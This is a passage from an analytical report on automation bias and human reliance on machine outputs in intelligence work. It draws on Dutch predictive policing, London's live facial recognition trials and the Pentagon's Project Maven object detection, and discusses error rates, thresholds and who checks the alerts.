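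Another analyst came to trust a tool with poor precision but good recall, because missing a real threat would have been worse than reading some false alarms. With so much data, the analyst had little hope of finding the threats by hand and said there was "nothing to lose by using the tool". That is a good reason to read what the tool flags, but it does not justify assuming that the rest of the data contains no threats. That assumption could lead to omission errors.

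In a third account, users came to rely on a detection system even when it reported nothing. The system ran all the time but produced no output until it received the kind of signal it was built to find, and its users thought it was broken. After its first detection they used it extensively, and one felt "a lot less nervous when we didn't pick anything up" because they trusted the indicators that it was working. The users had been wrong to distrust the system, so they were right at first to trust it more. But one detection shows only that the system can detect something, and neither that nor an indicator light showing that it is on reveals how many signals it misses. Nobody reported a miss, so this isn't an omission error, but with this kind of trust one could happen unnoticed.

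Other people used a tool less after it had worked poorly for them. One participant in the 2022 study used a system less often because it made relevant reports hard to find, which meant spending hours each day combing through reports. A user whom Dorton and Stanley interviewed abandoned a search tool that returned too many results, some of them "garbage". For example, it might return a junior analyst's evaluation of a report when the user wanted the report itself. A user also stopped using a new search tool because it treated Boolean operators, such as AND and OR, differently from every older system.

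These decisions could be sensible, because an analyst with a better way to search loses little by dropping a worse one. The Boolean case is more doubtful, because the complaint was that the tool took "a liberal interpretation" of the operators, and a looser search can find things that a strict one misses. Calling any of these cases under-reliance would require knowing what the tool would have found after the person stopped using it.

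People who stop using a tool also stop learning about it, and some users in Dorton's interviews assumed that a system had improved in the meantime. One "would have assumed" that the developers had started from the earlier failures. Trust regained this way is more worrying than trust regained through a run of good results, because the user has seen no new evidence and may rely too much on a tool they once had good reason to doubt.

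Some users kept the tool and added checks. After losing trust in a system, one team went through every line of data before running it, which took a great deal of work. A reviewer routinely asked analysts to change one input and see whether the output changed as it should. The analysts learned to include this test in their briefings, but only "if they knew I was the reviewer". A less demanding reviewer might have received the same output without the test, and would have had no way of knowing how much it had been checked.

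One user told Dorton and Stanley about a new version of a display that showed the AI's annotations but not the raw data. Users protested because they had relied on small cues in the raw data to notice when "something's there but it hasn't tripped the computer". The raw data was later restored. In terms of the four conditions, the redesign had removed access to the contrary evidence that users needed to check the AI.

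### What colleagues do with the outputs

Participants often explained their trust in a system by referring to what other people did with it. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the thirty incidents and found 27 examples of this. "Supradyadic" means beyond the pair of one user and one machine. In the usual model, a user's trust depends on the environment and on factors such as explainability and utility. Dorton adds the ways in which other people interact with the system, but he didn't estimate how much each factor matters. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument, that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly and would gain from studying people at their real work.

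Of the 27 examples, 17 concern events before the participant used the system. In ten, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system, and in seven on the people who supplied or labelled its data. One participant lost trust after learning that analysts who labelled training data could not answer "I don't know" and had to choose a label. This was a good reason for doubt, because forced guesses make poor training data. Dorton accepts that cases like this may just be signs of poor performance, which the usual model already covers.

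Four more examples involve confirmation from people who weren't using the system. One participant's trust rose after another intelligence cell confirmed that the threat the AI had identified was in the area. This is a much better reason for trust than a colleague's endorsement, provided that the cell had its own evidence. Analysts elsewhere told another participant that an output must be inaccurate, but it turned out to be accurate. This is the study's clearest case of people rejecting a correct output, although the short quotation doesn't include their evidence.

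For *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* (2023), Block, Bookner and colleagues interviewed analysts with between six months and 26 years of experience about where their information comes from and where it goes. The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews, which lasted about an hour, and describe their findings as preliminary. Analysts said that some finished reports "die" in a database because notifications don't go out or the right people miss them. It often took a phone call to make sure the people who needed a report knew about it. Many analysts insisted they worked alone but also described relying on informal conversations.

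The findings include no case of an analyst accepting a wrong output, but the interviewers asked how information travels, not whether software was right. A missing notification could still cause an omission error if an analyst took it to mean that there was nothing new. The analysts who rang each other evidently didn't make that assumption.

In two of Dorton's examples, participants lost trust because their colleagues had become dependent on a system and could no longer recognise its mistakes. One said of the specialists who were supposed to supervise it that "they aren't able to pick out errors". *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, by Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, helps to explain how this can happen. They interviewed seven analysts in British defence intelligence using the critical decision method, which is closely related to the critical incident technique. Each analyst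 described one memorable task from start to finish, then checked a diagram that a researcher had drawn of it. The study left out one analyst whose role was very different. The remaining six worked on subjects such as cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups.

The researchers were interested in expertise, and they report no case of an analyst accepting a wrong machine output. They do describe how analysts guard against wrong conclusions in general. Four of the six mentioned colleagues who challenged their hypotheses, and four described recording their judgements and caveats with a trail back to the source reports. Much of their skill came from reading those reports daily, which taught them what was normal in their subject and so what was odd.

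Hepenstal and colleagues therefore warn against software that extracts names and other details from reports into a database if analysts then stop reading the reports. The tool would save time, but analysts would lose the background knowledge that lets them spot something unusual. The researchers inferred this, and none of the six described it happening. But it fits the complaint from Dorton's participants, and it complicates the test for automation bias. Two analysts might have the same contrary evidence on screen, but only the one who knows the subject would realise that it was contrary. If the other accepts the machine's answer, the cause may be lost skill more than too much trust in the machine.

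The clearest reports of people accepting wrong outputs come from two of the remaining examples, in which colleagues used verifiably incorrect outputs. One participant's team needed a month or longer to work out the real answer to a question. An AI tool could give a quick estimate, which new users passed on to their superiors as fact. The team's eventual answer differed from the estimate and was a range, which was "less satisfying" to people who had "already latched on to the AI output". The team had to tell its colleagues to admit to their bosses that they had been wrong.

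The new users seem to have over-relied on the tool, which is probably a case of automation bias. The team's answer wasn't ready when they passed on the estimate, but the tool was valid only for quick estimates, and they could have asked the experts about that limit. If the superiors received the number without a caveat, they had little reason to doubt it until the team reported. The participant lost trust "in [other] people's use of the tool" but still knew what the tool was good for, so their trust, at least, changed in the right direction.

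Participants usually described such mistakes as other people's. A naval participant said that search and rescue planners had received a bad geospatial product and couldn't find the errors because "our people didn't understand the theory behind what the machine was doing". Another user worried that analysts with an AI-driven dashboard "might just trust or accept what it says", without considering which variables it left out. People notice colleagues' mistakes more easily than their own and find them less embarrassing to describe. The interviewers had also asked about trust in a tool, so participants had no particular reason to bring up their own carelessness.

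Even an attentive colleague may be unable to tell which kind of mistake occurred. One participant lost trust in a system after something went unreported, and didn't know whether the AI had failed to see it or had flagged it and "a human disregarded it". If the AI missed it, the lack of an alert may have led to an omission error. If somebody dismissed a correct alert, the failure was under-reliance, unless that person had a good reason, such as a threshold for action that the case did not meet. A log of alerts and how people handled them would have answered the question, but the participant had no such log.

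## What have researchers seen inside police units?

Outsiders have compiled something close to such a log for a few police units, because the forces let them sit beside staff and record what people did with machine outputs. Military and national agencies rarely allow this, and it is unusual even in policing. The Register (2019), a technology news site, called the access that two academics had to London's facial recognition trials "unprecedented". Police intelligence staff work much as staff in other intelligence units do. An observer can see things that nobody would think to mention in an interview, such as an officer leaving to make a stop while colleagues are still comparing the photographs.

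### A map that nobody could explain

The longest of these studies, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva's *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), followed the introduction of predictive policing in the Netherlands. Predictive policing uses software to forecast where and when crimes will happen. According to Waardenburg's dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), she spent 565 hours observing between October 2016 and April 2019, mostly in the intelligence department of one police station in a large city, and conducted 33 interviews. She ran database searches for the staff and eventually taught newcomers to use the software.

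The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) divided the country into small squares and coloured those where a crime such as burglary was most likely in the coming week. Its predictions used 47 variables, including house prices and the time since the last burglary, but no data about individuals. Police managers decided where to send patrols, but they left using the map to the intelligence officers, a department of about 15 people who had until then looked up suspects and case numbers for colleagues. That job was low-status back-office work that required no knowledge of technology or police work.

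At first the intelligence officers sent managers every prediction. Preparing a week's list meant choosing a time slot from a menu 168 times and typing the predictions into a document. The officers were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true, and one told managers she had decided to "take CAS at face value". They didn't particularly believe the predictions, although sending them all looks like over-reliance. They assumed that the managers knew what the predictions were based on. The managers didn't know, and they found the lists too long to use.

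The officers then tried to interpret the predictions. They asked the data scientists why a square turned red, and received a list of variables that didn't show which had mattered in a given case. So they searched police records for explanations, and found reasons to doubt the predictions. If a burglary happened while the residents were out between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., CAS apparently counted it as an 8 a.m. burglary, which would explain why it predicted so many in the morning. The data scientists replied that their method was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars weren't allowed, the lead developer answered that it really was a parking area.

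The officers cut the weekly list from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 locations to two, and added details such as poor locks or the names of possible suspects. Managers liked this much better. But a suspect's name gave them a reason to believe the prediction, even though CAS had not used the name to make it. The officers also deleted burglary predictions for areas with no burglaries the week before, although CAS already took recent burglaries into account. Some of the deleted predictions may have been good.

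Eventually the officers chose the problems themselves. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that sorted past crime reports and made no predictions. One officer said they would spot a problem first and then "double-check it with CAS", which is closer to confirmation bias than to automation bias. Managers received a single slide with a short, unsourced recommendation, which they usually followed. The head of the intelligence department thought managers shouldn't be bothered with which tools the officers had used.

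By the end, the managers were relying on their intelligence officers' judgement without noticing that it had replaced the algorithm's. Before the switch, burglaries had fallen by 47% in a year and the station had won a national award, successes the managers credited largely to the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that the fall could have had other causes, such as criminals moving to cybercrime. If an interviewer had asked these managers how much they relied on AI, they would have overstated it.

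Nobody compared CAS's predictions with the officers' own, so it is unknown whether they were right to drop it. The comparison would have been hard to make, because if a patrol visits a red square and no burglary follows, the patrol may have deterred the burglar or the prediction may have been wrong. The study also focuses on one station, though intelligence officers from elsewhere agreed at national meetings that they needed to replace the predictions.

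### Forty-two matches in London

With facial recognition, it is much clearer who was right. Fussey and Murray's (2019) *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* covers the last six of the force's ten trials of live facial recognition, held between June 2018 and February 2019. Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, watched all six from beginning to end, mainly from the control room.

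Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared each face with a watchlist of up to 2,401 people. The software gave each pair of pictures a similarity score between 0 and 1 and raised an alert at 0.55 or above. Officers in an intelligence unit, usually in a van nearby, then compared the two pictures. If they found the match credible, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and checked an identity document or fingerprints.

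The system raised 46 alerts. Three came before the street teams were in place and one repeated an earlier match, which leaves 42. Sorting Fussey and Murray's record of each alert by place gives this funnel:

| | Matches | Rejected by officers | Acted on | Lost in the crowd | Checked and wrong | Checked and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford (2 days) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho (2 days) | 14 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
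| Romford (2 days) | 23 | 8 | 15 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 26 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers acted on at least 47% of the wrong matches. They acted on 14 matches that turned out to be wrong and rejected 16 others, which nobody checked. If all 16 were wrong, officers acted on 14 of 30 wrong matches, or 47%. The share would be higher if some of the rejected matches were right, or if any of the four people lost in the crowd had been wrongly matched.

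Fussey and Murray call the human judgement of matches "extremely unreliable", though it did improve the odds somewhat. Leaving out the four lost people, and again assuming that the rejected matches were wrong, 21% of all matches were right, compared with 36% of those officers acted on. However, officers were supposed to decide on the balance of probability, meaning that a match should be more likely right than wrong, and 36% is well short of that.

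### Why a doubtful match still led to a stop

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", which came largely from how the police had organised the work. In Stratford the street officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds. To gain time, officers in the control room sometimes radioed a description while still deciding whether to accept the match. Every time they did this, an attempted stop followed, even when they then rejected the match. During the last trial, the policy was to intervene when officers in the van disagreed.

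The briefings were also contradictory. At every briefing, officers heard that an alert alone never confirmed an identity, but at one an officer also said the technology was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. At Stratford, officers rejected none of the system's matches. They first rejected one midway through the third trial, when the system matched a passer-by to a much older woman.

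The officers in Soho were more sceptical, acting on two of at least ten wrong matches. In Romford the share rose again to seven of 15, assuming as before that the rejected matches were wrong. This was probably because street officers there had working handheld devices, which received alerts at the same time as the van and also showed candidates below the 0.55 threshold. The devices were meant to provide a second check, but street officers never turned down a stop that the control room wanted and often went ahead with one it had refused. A stop therefore needed only one of the two groups to accept the match. Three of the wrong stops in Romford were ones the control room had refused. In one, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. Without these three cases, the control room's own rate of acting on wrong matches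 across all six trials is 11 of 30, or 37%.

This only partly fits the four conditions for automation bias, since officers had little time to find contrary evidence and may have stopped people to check matches they doubted. In the clearest case, in Soho, an officer whose radio and tablet had both failed ran after a matched person, who turned out to be the wrong one. A later review found important differences between the two pictures, which he might have seen with another minute to look.

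Greater scepticism would also have led police to miss correct matches. On the second day in Soho, officers in the van were concluding that an age difference ruled out a match, but a colleague had already gone out and stopped the person, who was wanted. In Romford, officers in the van rejected a match, but street officers followed it up and it led to an arrest. These were two of only eight correct matches in the study.

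Another possible remedy is a match threshold of 0.61, applied on the handheld devices too. In the similarity scores that Fussey and Murray list for Soho and Romford, all nine wrong matches that led to a completed stop scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight right ones scored at least 0.61. The threshold would have prevented all nine wrong stops and lost two right ones. It is chosen in hindsight from 17 cases, but it would have helped more than another reminder to use discretion.

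### The police reply, and the system since

Fussey and Murray sent the Metropolitan Police a draft, but the force chose not to use its right of reply. Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, an article for a police trade magazine, that the force attacked the findings after publication. Thompson writes that the force commissioned the research, but Fussey and Murray state that the study was externally funded.

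Part of the wider dispute is about how to calculate the error rate. Some evaluators divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives a tiny percentage because cameras scan thousands of faces an hour. This is the right figure for a passer-by who wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged, but an officer responding to an alert needs the system's precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. In 2018 and 2019, most alerts were wrong.

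The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the system scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and falsely flagged ten people, or 0.0003%. Deployments led to 962 arrests, none of them following a false alert. If most of those arrests began with an alert, nearly all alerts are now correct. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Shaun Thompson, whom the system had wrongly identified in February 2024, was bringing a legal challenge with the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

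Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly matched and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. They therefore acted on six of ten wrong matches, compared with at least 14 of 30 in the trials. Ten cases are too few to show that officers have become less careful, and the four may have included people they couldn't find. But nothing in the figures suggests that officers' checks have improved. The improvement came from the system, which now produces far fewer false alerts, so an officer who presumes that an alert is right will rarely be wrong.

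SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, in which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026), mentions one reported misidentification. The Metropolitan Police planned to bring fixed cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of the year, while critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) accused police of "rushing ahead" without regulation. By contrast, London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a £320,000 trial that produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, as Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from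 rail trial*.

### When the truth arrives in minutes

When police stop someone in the street, an identity document or a fingerprint shows within minutes whether the match was right. Most intelligence work lacks such a quick check. This check allowed Fussey and Murray to count errors, and it may be why officers grew more sceptical after Stratford, where every stop was a mistake. A doubtful match also does limited harm if the next step is a conversation, although the stop in Romford probably felt serious to the boy. An analyst who passes on a doubtful vehicle detection, expecting someone else to check it, can't count on anyone being there to ask the driver for papers. If a strike follows, it may destroy the evidence that the analyst was wrong.

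The Dutch case is closer to national intelligence work, because nobody learned for certain which predictions had been right, and the staff came up with their own explanations instead. Armed forces could also repeat the organisational mistakes made in both countries. A headquarters that sends the same alert to two teams, and acts if either believes it, has the same bias towards action as London. If its commanders receive one-line recommendations with no information about where they came from, they know as little about the source as the Dutch managers did.

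Even in London, the police could find out whether a match was correct only if officers stopped the person. If officers rejected a correct match or the cameras missed a wanted person, that person walked on and the results did not show the error. The police could partly check for the cameras' misses with a second watchlist of photographs of their own officers and technical staff, which they used to monitor the system's performance. A unit could test its people in a similar way by planting a few false alerts among the real ones, as the researchers did with the radiologists' mammograms. Such tests matter more as the system improves, because an officer who sees ten false alerts in a year gets very little practice at spotting them.

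## What happened when video analysts were given object detection?

Unlike the London police, analysts who watch drone video can rarely check a match quickly. When the Pentagon gave some of them object detection in 2017, they could judge the software only by looking at the same picture it had processed, and many soon stopped using it.

### Watching video before Maven

A drone crew has a pilot and a sensor operator, who points the camera. The screeners who watch the video usually sit elsewhere, often on another continent, and work in shifts that cover the whole flight. They type what they see into a chat window, for example that two adults have left a building and one is carrying something long. The crew and the ground force act on these messages, which don't show how blurred the picture was or how long the screener looked at it. At Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, imagery analysts trained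 for more than a year, mainly on still images, and then took only a short certification for video.

There was also too much video for analysts to watch. In 2010 the Air Force's intelligence chief, David Deptula, predicted that the Air Force would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) repeated the warning, with charts from *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012) by RAND, which does much of its research for the US armed forces. Deptula's successor, Larry James, cited a RAND estimate that the Air Force would need more than 100,000 analysts by 2016. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*, he concluded that software would have to take over the watching.

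That estimate covered everything that came from the Air Force's surveillance aircraft. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in an investigation that Truthout published, put the video alone at nearly half a million hours a year. Watching all of it once would keep about 280 people busy full time, and watching it in teams of five would take about 1,400. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes such a team, five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

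RAND's *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013) had already recommended software that would direct analysts to the significant frames. It also called for standard tests on "truthed" data, meaning footage for which the testers know the right answers in advance. Eight years later, *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021) found that routine tasks still kept analysts from larger questions.

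### What the detector puts on the screen

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved Project Maven in April 2017 after a demonstration. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the demonstration cost $120,000 and showed software that put a white dot on a drone video whenever a certain object appeared. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel, ran the project. Its public purpose was to get through hours of footage, but Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use it for targeting.

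Video is a series of still frames, often about 30 a second, and Maven's early detectors processed each frame separately. Such a detector picks out regions of the frame and gives each one a label, such as "vehicle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. As with the police's face matches, there is a set threshold, and the software draws a box only around regions that score at or above it. If a region falls just short, the analyst sees ordinary video and can't tell that the software almost flagged something.

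Lowering the threshold finds more objects and also produces more false boxes. Suppose some footage contains 100 vehicles, along with rocks, sheds and shadows that look a little like vehicles. These invented figures show what three settings might do:

| Threshold | Vehicles boxed | Vehicles missed | False boxes | Share of boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 380 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 40% |
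| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 83% |

At 0.3 the screener has to dismiss four false boxes for every real vehicle, and will probably want to turn the detector off. At 0.8 the boxes are nearly always right and pleasant to work with, but half the vehicles have none. A screener who gets used to that setting and starts looking only where there is a box will miss many vehicles. The lower setting is more annoying but protects better against omission errors, provided screeners can tolerate it.

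The threshold also explains an early complaint from users that boxes blinked on and off when nothing in the scene had moved. If the threshold is 0.5 and a parked truck scores 0.52 in one frame, 0.48 in the next and 0.51 in the one after, its box disappears in the second frame and returns in the third.

### Switched off in Somalia

The team met Work's goal of having AI in the field by the end of 2017 by sending object detectors to Baladogle, a base in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The team also knew a commander there, at a time when the armed services were resisting the project.

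The detectors worked badly and were hard to connect to the older systems on the base. The boxes flickered and the software flagged everything, which distracted the analysts, and they very quickly stopped using it. Manson writes that the software "may as well have been in a closet", and in Kraus's account, special operators disconnected it.

Maven then sent a contractor who understood drone screening to work alongside the analysts. The contractor was in effect free labour for the unit, and persuaded the analysts to try the software again while adjusting how it displayed detections. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, since a blob might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. A blob also makes the software harder to check, because it hides the pixels that could show that a detection was wrong.

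The breakthrough came during a live raid, when the software marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had spotted. Even some of Maven's sceptical supporters began to change their minds. But Kraus adds that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time.

The early Somali episode meets three of the four conditions for automation bias. The analysts had a machine output, it was often wrong, and the contrary evidence was on the same screen. But they didn't follow the output, and rejecting it was mostly sensible. Disconnecting the software may have been partly under-reliance, because it also removed the boxes that were right. A correct box was very useful in the raid, but that doesn't settle whether the analysts should have kept the software on all along, since nobody has reported how many empty bushes it had marked before then.

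Cukor would have drawn a different lesson, since he argued that putting AI on the battlefield before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and to teach people to trust it. He was partly right, because the problem of box or blob might never have come up in a laboratory. But analysts first used the tool when it was at its worst and gave up on it, and they returned to it only with the help of someone on site.

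By 2018 Maven's software was at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, but many of its intended users were still reluctant to use it.

### From desert to snow

To train a detector, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and label them, and a program adjusts the model until its boxes resemble theirs. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the military services. Manson told The Wire China, a news magazine, that they were inconsistent and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on the imagery. The project then tried a series of companies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

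The training examples came largely from the Middle East, and the detectors did poorly on anything that looked different. In the Philippines, where the objects were unfamiliar and the background mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the software failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow. It also couldn't distinguish a working tank from one with its turret blown off, which made it useless for assessing damage after a strike. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%.

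The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, was then using Maven to help Ukraine. Its staff and their contractors gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian armour lined up on the way to Kyiv, and had Microsoft, Amazon and others retrain the models on them. Manson told Bateman that some of this retraining happened overnight, but the full recovery took longer. According to Kraus, the corps was not frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians until May. It chose that term to avoid calling them targets. On some days it passed 70, and on its busiest day 267.

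The staff noticed the failure partly because it was widely known that there were tanks on that road, so an image of it without boxes was obviously wrong. If the detector failed as badly on a forest track that nobody was thinking about, the image would also have no boxes, and an analyst could easily conclude that there were no tanks. That would be an omission error if the tanks were visible to anyone who looked. Nobody has reported such an error from Ukraine, but people would be unlikely to learn of one.

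### How often was it right?

The published figures for field performance are few, and sources rarely say what "accuracy" means.

| Setting | Reported result | Result for people on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, after a week | About 80% accurate on people, vehicles and types of building | None reported |
| Early operations | More than half of detections wrong | None reported |
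| Philippines | 30% or lower | None reported |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% | None reported |
| Tanks, various kinds of imagery | About 60%, and 30% in snow | 84%, with no separate figure for snow |
| Experimental Air Force recogniser, 2021 | About 25% | None reported |

The result from the first combat trials, which Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* took from the news site Defense One, and the report that most detections were wrong could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. With the threshold at 0.5 in the invented example, the software draws boxes around 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its boxes are false. A programme manager could honestly report the first figure while an annoyed screener reported the second.

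Only the tank figures compare the software with people. They come from Bloomberg, and the Kyiv Independent repeated them in an article on Maven's mixed results. Maven's staff had struggled for years to find such a baseline. They also thought the comparison slightly unfair, because software can scan areas that no human team could cover and flag likely objects for a person to check. Still, people's 84% against the software's 60% gives soldiers good reason to trust their own eyes when they disagree with it. One Maven team member nevertheless told Manson, when talking about friendly fire, that "the machine can't be worse than a human."

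Detection software can help a soldier who finds more tanks than it does. If both percentages are the share of tanks found, the soldier misses 16 of every 100. If the software's misses are unrelated to the soldier's, it will find about ten of those 16, leaving six. In practice the two probably miss many of the same tanks, because a tank under a net is hard for both to find, so the gain would be smaller. Still, this gain is why the raid in Somalia impressed people, and why it can be a mistake to switch off a tool that performs worse than its user.

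In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental Air Force target recogniser, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Nothing links the recogniser to Maven. Its developers had trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, and the testers then fed it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence scores implied 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

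No analyst was relying on the recogniser, so the test did not directly measure automation bias, but its results undermine a common safeguard. A unit that gets too many false boxes will naturally raise the threshold to 0.8, but with scores like these, most of the false boxes would still appear. An analyst who had learned to check only the doubtful detections would check the wrong ones, and the only protection left would be her own look at the image.

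### The 18th Airborne Corps

The best study of a unit using Maven is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a brief from CSET, the Georgetown centre that also published the account of Patriot. It describes how the 18th Airborne Corps built the Maven Smart System, a platform that displays detections along with other intelligence and carries a proposed target through to approval. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched a development exercise. She deliberately left out the details of the system. Most of the interviewees had helped to build or pay for the system, and had reason to be proud of it.

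Even so, Probasco's interviews include the clearest account of users calibrating their trust. Some soldiers were hostile at first, and one said, in effect, that the software didn't work. Later, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, though it still functioned. They told the developers, who improved it for different conditions. Operators also switched an algorithm off at times because they had seen its accuracy drop. Probasco calls this "justified skepticism". The soldiers in the corps knew when the tool was failing and could get it fixed, whereas people in Somalia gave up on it altogether.

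The analysts had unusual advantages. Developers worked beside them in exercises and on deployments, the software went through a cycle of changes and tests every 90 days, and a company called MORSE tested the algorithms continuously. A unit that received the software without an engineer would be less likely to notice if the software got worse, and would have nobody to report it to.

Probasco's best-known finding is that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people did this, with one person handling each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

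The staff saving may have come largely from automating data collection, so it does not show that each image now gets a hundredth of the attention. Cukor has said that before such tools, people spent about 97% of their time collecting the data and 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, a much smaller staff can look at each picture for as long as before. Probasco did not measure the time per image or the errors. The general who championed the system judged it by how efficient the targeting became, so the people building it had little reason to count how often a user accepted a bad detection.

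Kraus quotes another officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may be automation bias, but as with Analyst A, agreement alone doesn't prove it. The detections may have been obvious, such as tanks in an open field.

### Maven in 2026

Maven began as a detector for drone video but is now mainly a platform, and far more people use it than ever watched the video. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*), and a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps widened access in October (Vincent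 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO has had its own version since 2025, and Poland has also bought the software (Adamowski 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

Detections still appear in yellow boxes, and people are still supposed to review and confirm them. The platform also combines well over a hundred streams of data, suggests which weapon to use and includes language models. US forces have used it to help select targets in the war with Iran. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000.

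CSIS describes the system's improvement since Probasco's study as dramatic, so the 60% and 30% figures for tanks are out of date, but no newer comparable figures are public. Accounts of recent work are mixed. In 2025 Maven's staff showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson also told The Wire China that accuracy on Chinese vessels was still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of spray on a drone boat's only camera could interrupt tracking.

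People can have more errors to catch even when accuracy improves, if the number of proposals also grows. Suppose that 40% of proposed targets were wrong when a command could handle 100 a day, and that only 5% are wrong now that it can handle 5,000. The number of wrong proposals has risen from 40 a day to 250. They are also harder to find, because only one proposal in 20 is wrong, compared with two in five before.

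### Two kinds of user

Professional imagery analysts may still be as cautious as the analysts in Somalia. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who used to run analysis at the NGA, writes that American intelligence and defence organisations still rely heavily on analysts who scan images, identify objects and judge changes by hand. They treat a model's output as advice even when the model does better than people working alone. She says this is because analysts answer personally for their judgements, there is little doctrine on what to do with a confidence score, and some worry about what their role will be if a machine examines the images first. She adds that organisations hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, a double standard that the British officials' exercise couldn't test for.

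If she is right about the models, this is under-reliance. However, she is making a case for wider adoption, and she argues from experience without counting the good detections that analysts threw away. Her paper also gives a reason for caution. A general analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Labelled examples for such fine distinctions are hard to get and go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment. An analyst may therefore be right to reject "T-90" even if the software almost never mistakes a truck for a tank.

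Maven has also moved towards its other users, who are in operations. Manson says much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence organisations and deliver AI directly to the people who run operations. Probasco reports that this caused friction, partly because it took money from the intelligence side. It may also have changed who checks the boxes. A screener who has watched one valley for six months would know that a farmer parks his tractor under a particular tree. An operations officer looking at a map of a whole country probably wouldn't, and would find it much harder to get evidence that a box was wrong. In the process Probasco saw, intelligence analysts still reviewed images highlighted by the software before anyone chose a target. But Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 found that computers were replacing people at three of six points where the targeting process had used a human,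 and that at another the human was becoming a supervisor.

Some changes should make it easier for analysts to check a box against something other than the video it came from. In 2025 the Air Force finished reorganising its video units into analysis and exploitation teams. Carriere's *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components* describes these teams as combining data from space and other sources instead of dividing the work by type of aircraft.

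### What nobody has counted

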